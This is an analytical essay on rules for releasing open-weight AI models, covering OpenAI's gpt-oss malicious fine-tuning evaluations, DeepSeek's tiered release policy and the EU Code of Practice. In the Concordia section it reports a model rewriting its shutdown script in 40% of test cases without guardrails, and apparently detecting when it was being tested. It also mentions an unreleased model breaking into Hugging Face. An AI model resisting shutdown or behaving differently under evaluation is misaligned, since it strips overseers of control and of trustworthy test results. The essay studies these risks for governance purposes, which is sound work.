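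In biology, the fine-tuned model came closer to the High threshold. It beat at least one expert baseline on two of the four main tests, so the case for rating it below High relied heavily on the other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where it beat none. OpenAI had trained it specifically to troubleshoot protocols, using real ones in which o3 had planted errors, and it still fell short of the experts. Its low scores are therefore better evidence of a real weakness than they would have been without that training.

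Both tests are small, though. ProtocolQA has 108 questions. TroubleshootingBench has 52, and OpenAI compared models' scores on it with the 80th percentile of 12 experts, which is roughly the third-best expert's score. On a test that size, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 36% a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A model would have to score well below the experts for the test to show with much confidence that it was worse.

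Another reason OpenAI gave for reassurance is that the model handles only text, so it would be of limited use for laboratory work that depends on looking at things. Someone misusing the model could partly work around this by describing what they saw or by using another model to read the images.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web. Removing refusals is cheap, so the adversary with millions of dollars to spend had a smaller advantage over an ordinary misuser than one might expect.

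### A comparison that moved during the test

Whether releasing gpt-oss would advance the open frontier depended partly on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1-0528, but was less reliable than o3 and went into less depth. On that evidence, the release would have advanced the open frontier somewhat.

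Moonshot and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which changed the baseline for the marginal test. OpenAI added both models to its comparisons and concluded that they had caught up enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio had already finished its work, so nobody ran its four tests on the new models before the launch.

Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models they tested, and that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open-weight models even without malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's "no" therefore means that gpt-oss was not far ahead on most tests, which is a weaker claim than saying it added nothing.

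OpenAI's safety case needed comparisons with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen to show that the added risk of gpt-oss was small, but the company was less willing to compare ordinary performance in public. Goldman reports that it declined to benchmark gpt-oss against either model at the launch briefing and left that to others.

### Who approved the release

The results went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company that oversees the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, the group concluded that even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own advanced training methods, gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

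This finding is about capability, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on release. Under the framework, the committee can find that a model is below the threshold and recommend no further action, find that it has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the committee's participation, so the committee cannot block a launch by withholding its opinion. The board of directors can reverse the leadership's decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review it.

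The Safety Advisory Group's finding removed the framework's main obstacle to releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI has not said who made the final decision, what the group recommended beyond its finding on capability, or whether any member disagreed.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

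METR published its own account in October 2025. OpenAI had shown it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, a smaller closed model. The reviewers also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. The draft's preliminary results were for o4-mini, and METR later judged OpenAI's follow-up from the published paper. Its review therefore covers how OpenAI tested and does not independently measure how dangerous gpt-oss is.

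METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of the four biology evaluations on which o3 had not outscored the experts. METR asked for extra checks on that test and for training data that resembled it more closely. It also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, to show how scores rise with more attempts, and to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

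OpenAI did most of this. It reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It also added the protocols with planted errors to the training data and built TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviewers. These improvements were substantial because they strengthened the evidence on which the biology verdict depended.

It turned down three of the highly urgent recommendations:

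- Reviewers wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, across all its tests. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from the rest.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it gave a safety signal no other test provided. Without it, the case that gpt-oss fell short of experts would have rested mostly on the brand-new TroubleshootingBench.
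- They proposed measuring what an attacker could do with a closed model and an open one together, using the open model wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise would reveal little.

The last proposal seems to have been good, but OpenAI could not carry it out with the available tests. An attacker with gpt-oss also has access to ChatGPT, so the open model might matter most for the few steps that ChatGPT refuses to help with. OpenAI would have needed test questions that were actually dangerous to measure that.

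METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations and fully adopted five of them. METR counted 8 of its 17 recommendations overall as fully adopted, while OpenAI counted 9. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches the High threshold, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. Its remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published any.

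METR also said that it "did not attempt a holistic assessment of the model's overall capabilities" and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI did not ask it about actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest reasons and publishes the result for others to build on. That seems at least as likely as a malicious group spending millions of dollars, and it could make the same capabilities publicly available.

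A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove one passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one point on which METR remained dissatisfied. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, as companies normally do, so outsiders cannot see how the description of the criteria changed before publication.

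### What result would have blocked the release?

OpenAI had a written condition for stopping the release. If the Safety Advisory Group had found that fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to High capability, the framework would have required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and it is hard to see what safeguards could have done so. OpenAI lists three ways to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a High model. The model may resist misuse, the company may monitor use and intervene, or only trustworthy people may have access. Fine-tuning removes most of the model's resistance, and a company that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use or restrict access.

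Filtering dangerous material out of the training data counts towards resistance to misuse, and its effect remains after the weights are released. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. But when Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which did not have the same cuts, they found no clear difference in biological ability. They suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by restoring the missing data, although they also list this as something that could make the model more capable. Either way, if a fine-tuned copy had reached High despite the filtering, OpenAI could hardly have offered the filtering as the safeguard.

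On a plain reading of the framework, a finding of High would have ruled out an open release of that model. The framework allows some exceptions. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition would be hard to meet with open weights, because one downloadable model can be more protective than another only through safeguards that survive fine-tuning. OpenAI's leadership may also accept remaining risk. In its 2024 comments to NTIA, OpenAI said that releasing the weights of a severely risky model might depend on stronger outside defences, such as screening of DNA orders, and on advance warning to operators of critical infrastructure.

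It is much less clear what scores would have stopped the release. The framework calls for "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a given capability level. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose what they were, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The model card gives one such threshold, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI published it together with the result.

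Since o3 had already passed the experts elsewhere and remained below High, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that beat strong experts on both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench would probably have triggered at least a deeper investigation. It would not necessarily have led to a finding of High, because the framework lets the group weigh all the evidence and does not bind it to any score.

METR suggests that a developer could share its concrete thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before running the tests, and update them regularly as new tests appear. This would take OpenAI very little effort. Publishing the thresholds might tempt developers to train models to score just below them, but sharing them privately with reviewers would avoid most of that problem.

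OpenAI seems to have set no limit on how far gpt-oss could advance the open frontier. It never said how large an advance would be "significant", and nothing in the framework forbids it to release a model that is below High but well ahead of other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say only that they gave the comparison with other open-weight models more weight than in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do so little after publication. If Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking had come out a month later, the comparison would have been less favorable to release, but OpenAI's policy would not have required it to act on the result.

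### How much did the results matter?

OpenAI's claim about the tests' influence is modest. Wallace and colleagues write only that the findings "contributed to our decision", so the results could have been decisive or just one favourable item among many. The version of the abstract for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, no longer mentions the decision. In it, they say that the tests persuaded them that publishing the model would add only limited harm. The change may only be an edit for an academic audience, but the later claim is easier to defend, because researchers can vouch for what they concluded from their tests better than for why their company launched a product.

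The best argument that the tests mattered, even though the model passed, is that OpenAI set up the process before it knew the results. It promised in March to study fine-tuning and wrote this into its policy in April. In July it delayed the launch for more safety testing, while Chinese rivals were releasing strong open models. It also let outsiders criticise the method and made the tests harder in response. If the Safety Advisory Group had rated the model High, Altman could still have released it, but only by overriding a published policy. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary, so an override would have been hard to keep quiet.

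However, OpenAI could probably have predicted that gpt-oss would stay at or below the level of o3 in the fine-tuning tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model comes close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned o4-mini maliciously and tested it before the reviewers made their suggestions. OpenAI's earlier decision to release a model of that strength, rather than a stronger one, may have done the most to limit the risk.

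OpenAI has not said that safety was the reason for that choice, and it had commercial reasons to hold back its best work. Goldman cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that OpenAI built gpt-oss from publicly known components to avoid revealing the techniques behind its paid models. A company that holds back its best work for commercial reasons will tend to pass a test that compares its open model with its best closed one, whether or not the test influences what it releases.

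There is also no sign that the results changed gpt-oss itself. OpenAI ran the tests in the paper on a near-final version and released one with similar capabilities. The finding that data filtering had made no clear difference could have been a reason to filter more strictly and train again. But the larger model had taken 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train, so retraining it would have been very expensive, and it had already passed the tests.

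The framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions and any other decisive information. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published the two questions, its answers and a good deal of evidence for them. It did not publish an estimate of the benefits or explain how it would have weighed them against a worse test result. On balance, the record suggests that the tests were a real condition for the release and that OpenAI had good reason to expect the model to meet it.

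Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High. They say developers will then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after determining that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity and after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

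## What release rules have developers written down?

OpenAI keeps most of its models closed, so its rules on publishing weights rarely apply. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and on 3 December 2026 it described for the first time when it would withhold them. It did so in the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, posted in the transparency section of its website.

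Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's site by the next day, 4 December, and takes its details from copies that social media users had saved. No press report up to 5 December mentions its return or an explanation from DeepSeek. The document had led many developers to worry that DeepSeek would stop publishing weights. The company may have removed it in response, or to correct something. DeepSeek may still be following the internal policy that the document summarised, but without a public text, outsiders would have no way of knowing if the rules changed.

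### What DeepSeek assesses

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each channel needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for the hosted service doesn't automatically qualify for open release.

The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, meaning mainly the ability to attack computer systems on a large scale.
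- **Chemical and biological risks**, where a model makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, spread or use.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or sways someone who makes very consequential decisions.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-replication, deception and power-seeking here.

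The EU Code of Practice names almost the same four risks.

In each domain, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model's tendencies matter a lot for loss of control and for accidents in general, but much less for deliberate misuse of open weights, because someone who fine-tunes the model can change them.

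### The three tiers

DeepSeek next compares the model with two groups of reference models. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes these as the strongest models anyone can download and the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. DeepSeek uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers in each domain. Overall ability doesn't count, since a mediocre model might still be unusually good at, say, biology.

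| Tier | Capability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight reference, but below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without service-layer guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
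| L3 | At or above the frontier reference | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the committee |

Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists testing without guardrails among the conditions for L2. Guancha, Zhao and ChinaTechNews report that DeepSeek requires it for every model it plans to release openly, including those in L1, and they are probably right.

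In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and compares it with a level that it has decided not to cross. It bases its red lines on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five types of red line across the four domains, and each takes account of where the model runs, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes the harm possible. A biological red line might, for example, concern a person with little training who runs an unmonitored model that can correct their laboratory mistakes. (The example is invented, but it has the three elements.)

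Cheng reports that DeepSeek's analysts must record five things about each harm: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, how much the model adds to the risk, and how much it adds cumulatively. The last item is useful because looking only at what each model adds misses the build-up of many small increases in risk.

L2 models need "strict" safeguards, and DeepSeek gives priority to those that still work after release. The few available are filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, publishing information about it and attaching terms of use. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, so any restrictions would have to go outside the licence. Safety training is easy to undo, which leaves data filtering as the main technical safeguard against someone who has the weights, but Cheng mentions data cleaning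 only in general terms.

DeepSeek's committee for approving L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. This should help the evaluators resist pressure, but the committee that reads their results still includes people who build and sell the models.

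If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. It can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced that they will weaken the hacking abilities of their advanced models.

### One invented model

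Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model in all four domains with the service-layer guardrails turned off. The scores here are invented, and each is the percentage of tasks the model completes.

| Domain | New model | Best open-weight reference | Frontier reference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 64 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 52 | 68 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 47 | 58 | L1 |
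| Loss of control | 33 | 39 | 50 | L1 |

The new model's scores average slightly below 50 and the open-weight reference scores average slightly above 50, so a rule based on averages would not have singled out the new model. But DeepSeek's rule puts it in the highest tier, L3, for hacking, and one L3 domain is enough to trigger the strictest conditions.

For manipulation and loss of control, DeepSeek only has to do its ordinary assessment. For biology, it has to do a red-line analysis, apply any safeguards that will still work after publication, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval. For hacking, it must also show in the analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by some margin, and record this.

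If DeepSeek finds no margin in hacking, it cannot publish the weights, but it can still sell access to the model, provided its filters and monitoring make the hosted version safe enough. It can also retrain the model to be worse at hacking and test it again. At 66 the model would be in L2 for hacking, and at 62 it would be in L1.

### Filters off, refusals intact

Despite its name, the "guardrail-free" test is much milder than a test of the model at its worst. Zhao describes it as turning off the protections in the service layer and testing the model again, to approximate the state in which outsiders receive the weights. None of the detailed press accounts mentions fine-tuning the model first, so the model that DeepSeek tests still has its refusal training.

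This test covers the model as shipped, not a copy that has been specially trained or had its refusals removed. DeepSeek may test such copies anyway, but the published rule apparently didn't require it.

Leaving them out could easily change the verdict. Suppose the invented model refuses one in five of the biology questions even with the filters off. Its 55% score then comes from the 80% of questions it answered, so it got nearly 69% of those right. If it is equally good at the questions it refused, a refusal-removed copy would score above the frontier reference of 68. The model would then belong in L3, but DeepSeek would have put it in L2.

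If more safety training led the same model to refuse slightly more often, on a quarter of the questions, it would score just under 52% and fall in L1. DeepSeek could then publish the weights without any red-line analysis, even though the model's underlying knowledge would be the same.

Refusals by the reference models would cause the opposite error. Leading closed models often refuse biology questions, so if DeepSeek tests them through their ordinary interfaces, their scores will be too low and more candidates will reach L3. It would be better to deal with refusals directly than to hope the two errors cancel out. Testers can check the logs for refusals and exclude those questions, or train a copy of the model to comply, which takes little time or money. A full worst-case fine-tuning test costs more, and DeepSeek could reasonably reserve it for L2 and L3.

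### How rivals move the tiers

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model can change tier while it is still unreleased. Suppose another company launches a closed model that scores 78 on the hacking test. The frontier reference rises from 70 to 78, and the invented model, still at 71, drops from L3 to L2. If a different company then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the invented model drops to L1.

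The second drop is easier to defend than the first, because attackers could by then download a better model anyway, whereas they cannot download the closed model that caused the first drop. If the argument for the first drop is that defenders will have used the closed model to fix weaknesses before DeepSeek publishes, the rule should depend on how long they have had access, because a model launched the day before would give them hardly any time.

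The first drop also matters less, because L2 and L3 both require a red-line analysis. If the red line is a fixed level of harm, rivals' releases can't change it, and a model that crosses it should fail in either tier. The serious gap is in L1, where a model needs only the ordinary assessment even if the open-weight reference model is dangerous. If another developer recklessly published a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as dangerous and still be in L1. DeepSeek would then have to rely on its general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk, and on its analysts' estimates of cumulative risk.

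The conditions in L2 and L3 apply to DeepSeek only when its model matches or passes the best open-weight model in some domain. A company that stays just behind its competitors could follow the policy for years without doing a red-line analysis.

### A margin with no number

The L3 rule depends on the safety margin, and DeepSeek has not said how large that margin must be. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin. Outsiders therefore know neither the threshold nor the allowance for capabilities that testing failed to elicit, and an absolute test needs both numbers. As the press describes the rule, a very thin margin would satisfy it as well as a wide one, as long as someone at the company documents it.

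DeepSeek has decent reasons not to set a numerical limit. Test scores are only loosely related to harm, the tests change every few months, and hacking and manipulation would need different limits. But it could state a standard for release. For example, it could require a model to stay below the red line after a set amount of fine-tuning, or even if the model's true capability were at the top of the estimated range. Either rule would leave room for judgment, and outsiders could at least ask whether the company had followed it.

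Cheng reports that DeepSeek must use the model card for each release to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the domains it covered, and summarise the results, main conclusions and reasons for releasing. If DeepSeek does this, its next model cards will show how it applies the tiers, even if the policy itself doesn't return to the website. However, only released models get model cards, so the public may never hear about a model that the committee turned down.

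### What Concordia AI tested

About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to the assessment, DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings.

Concordia compared DeepSeek's model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found DeepSeek's model less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested. These areas are DeepSeek's four domains, with biology and chemistry counted separately. The model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

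If DeepSeek's own tests agreed with Concordia's, the model would have been in L1 in every domain, and so exempt from the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. But Concordia also found that the model beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. When gpt-oss beat experts on some of its biology tests, OpenAI had to argue that other tests showed it was still below the High threshold. DeepSeek's tiers are based only on how a model performs against other models, so beating human experts doesn't affect its classification.

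The guardrails made a large difference to how the model behaved:

- In tests of whether the model would let itself be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.
- When attackers adapted their prompts to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain.
- Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, and helped most in biology.

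The last result counts against open release, because the filters had the most effect in biology. Concordia warns that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy, especially with open weights.

The shutdown result is harder to interpret. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, particularly on this benchmark and on one about AI agents working against their operators, so Concordia advises caution about the figures for both. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the test as a puzzle and rewriting the script as a clever solution.

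Concordia tested the model only by sending it prompts through an interface and did not modify the weights. The assessment therefore shows how the model behaves without filters and how easily prompts can defeat its refusals, but it doesn't measure what fine-tuning would add. Concordia also checked its logs for refusals on the capability tests, which reduces the risk of mistaking refusals for a lack of capability.

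Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss more in biology than in hacking. If it does the same for DeepSeek's model, Concordia's conclusion about hacking would probably still hold, but its conclusion about biology would be less secure. However, the models are more than a year apart, and DeepSeek's might respond quite differently.

Concordia helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, worked with Z.ai on a separate framework for open weights, and has tested DeepSeek's model against Z.ai's. The terms of the assessment seem to protect it fairly well from interference by DeepSeek. But they don't provide a second opinion on Concordia's own judgments, such as where a red line should be, so DeepSeek would benefit from asking another organisation for one.

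### How the other rules compare

DeepSeek explicitly requires **separate approval for open weights**. OpenAI comes close, since under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework a decision to publish weights can by itself trigger a new assessment. In May 2026 the company added the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and EU law, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August could change the provisions on open weights.

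Meta's rules matter more now that the company has returned to open release. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that in August Meta announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a weapon. These thresholds are the same for downloadable and hosted models, but the type of release matters when Meta then assesses whether it can mitigate the risk, because it has far fewer ways to do so once the weights are public.

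Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, mostly covers models whose weights the company intends to protect. It sets out how well Google should guard those weights against theft, partly because a thief could remove the safeguards. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights of any model capable enough to need that protection.

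OpenAI has the clearest fine-tuning requirement, since its framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model meant for open release. DeepSeek's testers remove only the service-layer guardrails. Meta and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by what a model can do or how much it helps an attacker. These definitions don't specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities, which for open weights can matter as much as where the threshold is. If Meta's testers used an unmodified copy of Muse Spark, they could find it well below a threshold that a fine-tuned copy would cross.

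At OpenAI, a finding that a model has High capability should in practice rule out releasing its weights. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the safety committee reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before advising the leadership. Once a model reaches a critical capability level in Google DeepMind's framework, the company requires a written argument that the model is safe, and an internal governance body must accept that argument before general release.

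Meta takes special measures if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Under the first version of its framework, from 2025, it would stop developing such a model. It would also withhold a model at the next level down, "high", until it had reduced the risk. DeepSeek's rules bar the open release of L3 models without a recorded margin and of any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. All four companies decide internally whether a result is bad enough to trigger their rules.

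Mistral, a French company that has published the weights of many of its models, does not appear to have published a release rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, and Mistral is not among them. The company has signed the EU Code of Practice, which calls for a written safety framework for the most capable models, but outsiders currently can't tell what test result would stop Mistral from releasing a model.

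Where written policies exist, they are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* estimated in December 2025 that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of the twelve policies it reviewed. Similarly, if DeepSeek added OpenAI's fine-tuning requirement to its own separate approvals and domain-by-domain tiers, it would have a considerably better open-weight release rule than either company has published.

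## What must a developer document under the EU Code of Practice?

A company that offers a highly capable model in the European Union has legal duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply even if it rewrites or deletes its own voluntary release policy. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies it in the ten commitments that make up its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show the European Commission's AI Office that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance another way.

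A signatory has to set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to its model, and explain the result to the AI Office in a document called a Model Report. It doesn't need the AI Office's permission to publish weights.

### Which open-weight models have safety duties

The safety duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rule. A developer should estimate the number of operations before its main training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The developer can seek an exemption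 by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that safeguards such as filtered data or refusal training make it safe.

The compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations probably misses some important open-weight models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so the training took at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations (2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵), and probably less than half that, because real training runs usually reach less than half of a chip's peak speed. The model was therefore below the threshold, unless OpenAI spent a lot of computing on other work that counts, such as generating private training data. Yet after fine-tuning, it did about as well as o3 on several biology tests. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting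 of the Safety and Security chapter name o3 as an example of a model whose developer has these duties.

The Commission can designate a model in such cases, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. In principle, the developer of a model that matches the most advanced ones has these duties even without designation. But an original developer only has to notify the Commission when its model crosses the compute threshold, so a model just below the threshold could easily be on thousands of private machines before the Commission examined it.

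The Act's open-source exemptions cover paperwork and leave the safety duties in Article 55 in place. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, without charging, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that publication already makes the model fairly transparent. Transparency doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model, however, and a model with systemic risk doesn't qualify for the exemptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explicitly lists open-source models among those with the additional obligations.

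Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it and the developer is acting commercially, even if the download is free. The developer, not the repository, is responsible, wherever the developer is based.

People who fine-tune somebody else's model mostly have no duties. As a rough rule, the Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third as much computing as the original training. If they can't find out or estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is probably about what it took to train gpt-oss-120b. Someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars uses far less. The Commission justifies the one-third line by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would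 change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which include practically all malicious fine-tuning.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a signatory wants to publish the weights of a model above the compute threshold. As in the earlier invented example, the model answers 5% of 600 biology questions correctly as shipped, 41% with its refusals removed, and 48% after fine-tuning on specialist material.

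Before testing, Measure 2.2 requires the developer to write scenarios in which the model could cause harm and decide who the likely misusers are. Measure 3.2 then requires evaluations that follow Appendix 3, under which testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the misusers in the scenario. If those misusers could fine-tune the model on specialist material, the developer has to use the 48% figure. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and the resources to check whether refusals have lowered the scores. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

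The 5% is still useful for judging the safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires the developer to test how well its safeguards work under attack, and the jump from 5% to 41% shows that fine-tuning undoes refusal training. The developer therefore can't rely on refusal training to argue that the open release is safe.

Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to use state-of-the-art methods to estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The developer can give the estimate as a number or as a label such as "moderate", though the label is less informative than the reasoning behind it.

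The developer then compares the result with its acceptance criteria. Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. If the next tier begins at 60%, the capability threshold T is 60%. The developer must also apply a safety margin that accounts for capabilities the tests failed to elicit, later improvements and safeguards that attackers disable. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin. Adding 6 points for missed capabilities and 4 for statistical error brings the result to 58%, so the model stays below the next tier.

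The Code also limits how late a developer can set these criteria. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must finalise its safety framework, which contains the tiers, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. Since developers usually have to notify before or during training, the first version of the criteria should exist well before anyone fine-tunes the finished model. The developer must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. It can change the tiers later, but must record how and why and send the AI Office the new version. A change made soon after a bad result, such as raising the threshold from 60% to 65%, would look suspicious.

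Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the fine-tuned model had scored 58%, the total would have been 68%, and the developer would have had to hold back or restrict the release, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The measure also mentions withdrawal and recall, but it has little benefit once open weights have been uploaded.

This is mostly an absolute test. Measure 3.1 suggests looking at what other available models can do, but nothing in Measure 4.1 makes a dangerous model acceptable just because a rival has published an equally dangerous one. A signatory that wrote such a rule into its own criteria would have to justify to the AI Office how the rule keeps the overall risk acceptable, which would be difficult if the rival's model was already doing harm.

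### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report contains much of what OpenAI left out of its public account of gpt-oss. Measure 7.2 calls for:

- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the developer made the decision, and whether outside evaluators or others influenced it.

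For the invented model, the developer might include under the second item a fine-tuned copy that scores above 54% (the tier minus the 6-point allowance). The developer would then have something specific to look for after release.

Measure 7.3 requires signatories to report all the evaluation results needed to understand the risk, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and how scores differ between versions and from human baselines. A developer that signed the Code therefore couldn't report the 5% and leave out the 48%. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let an official see whether the model failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

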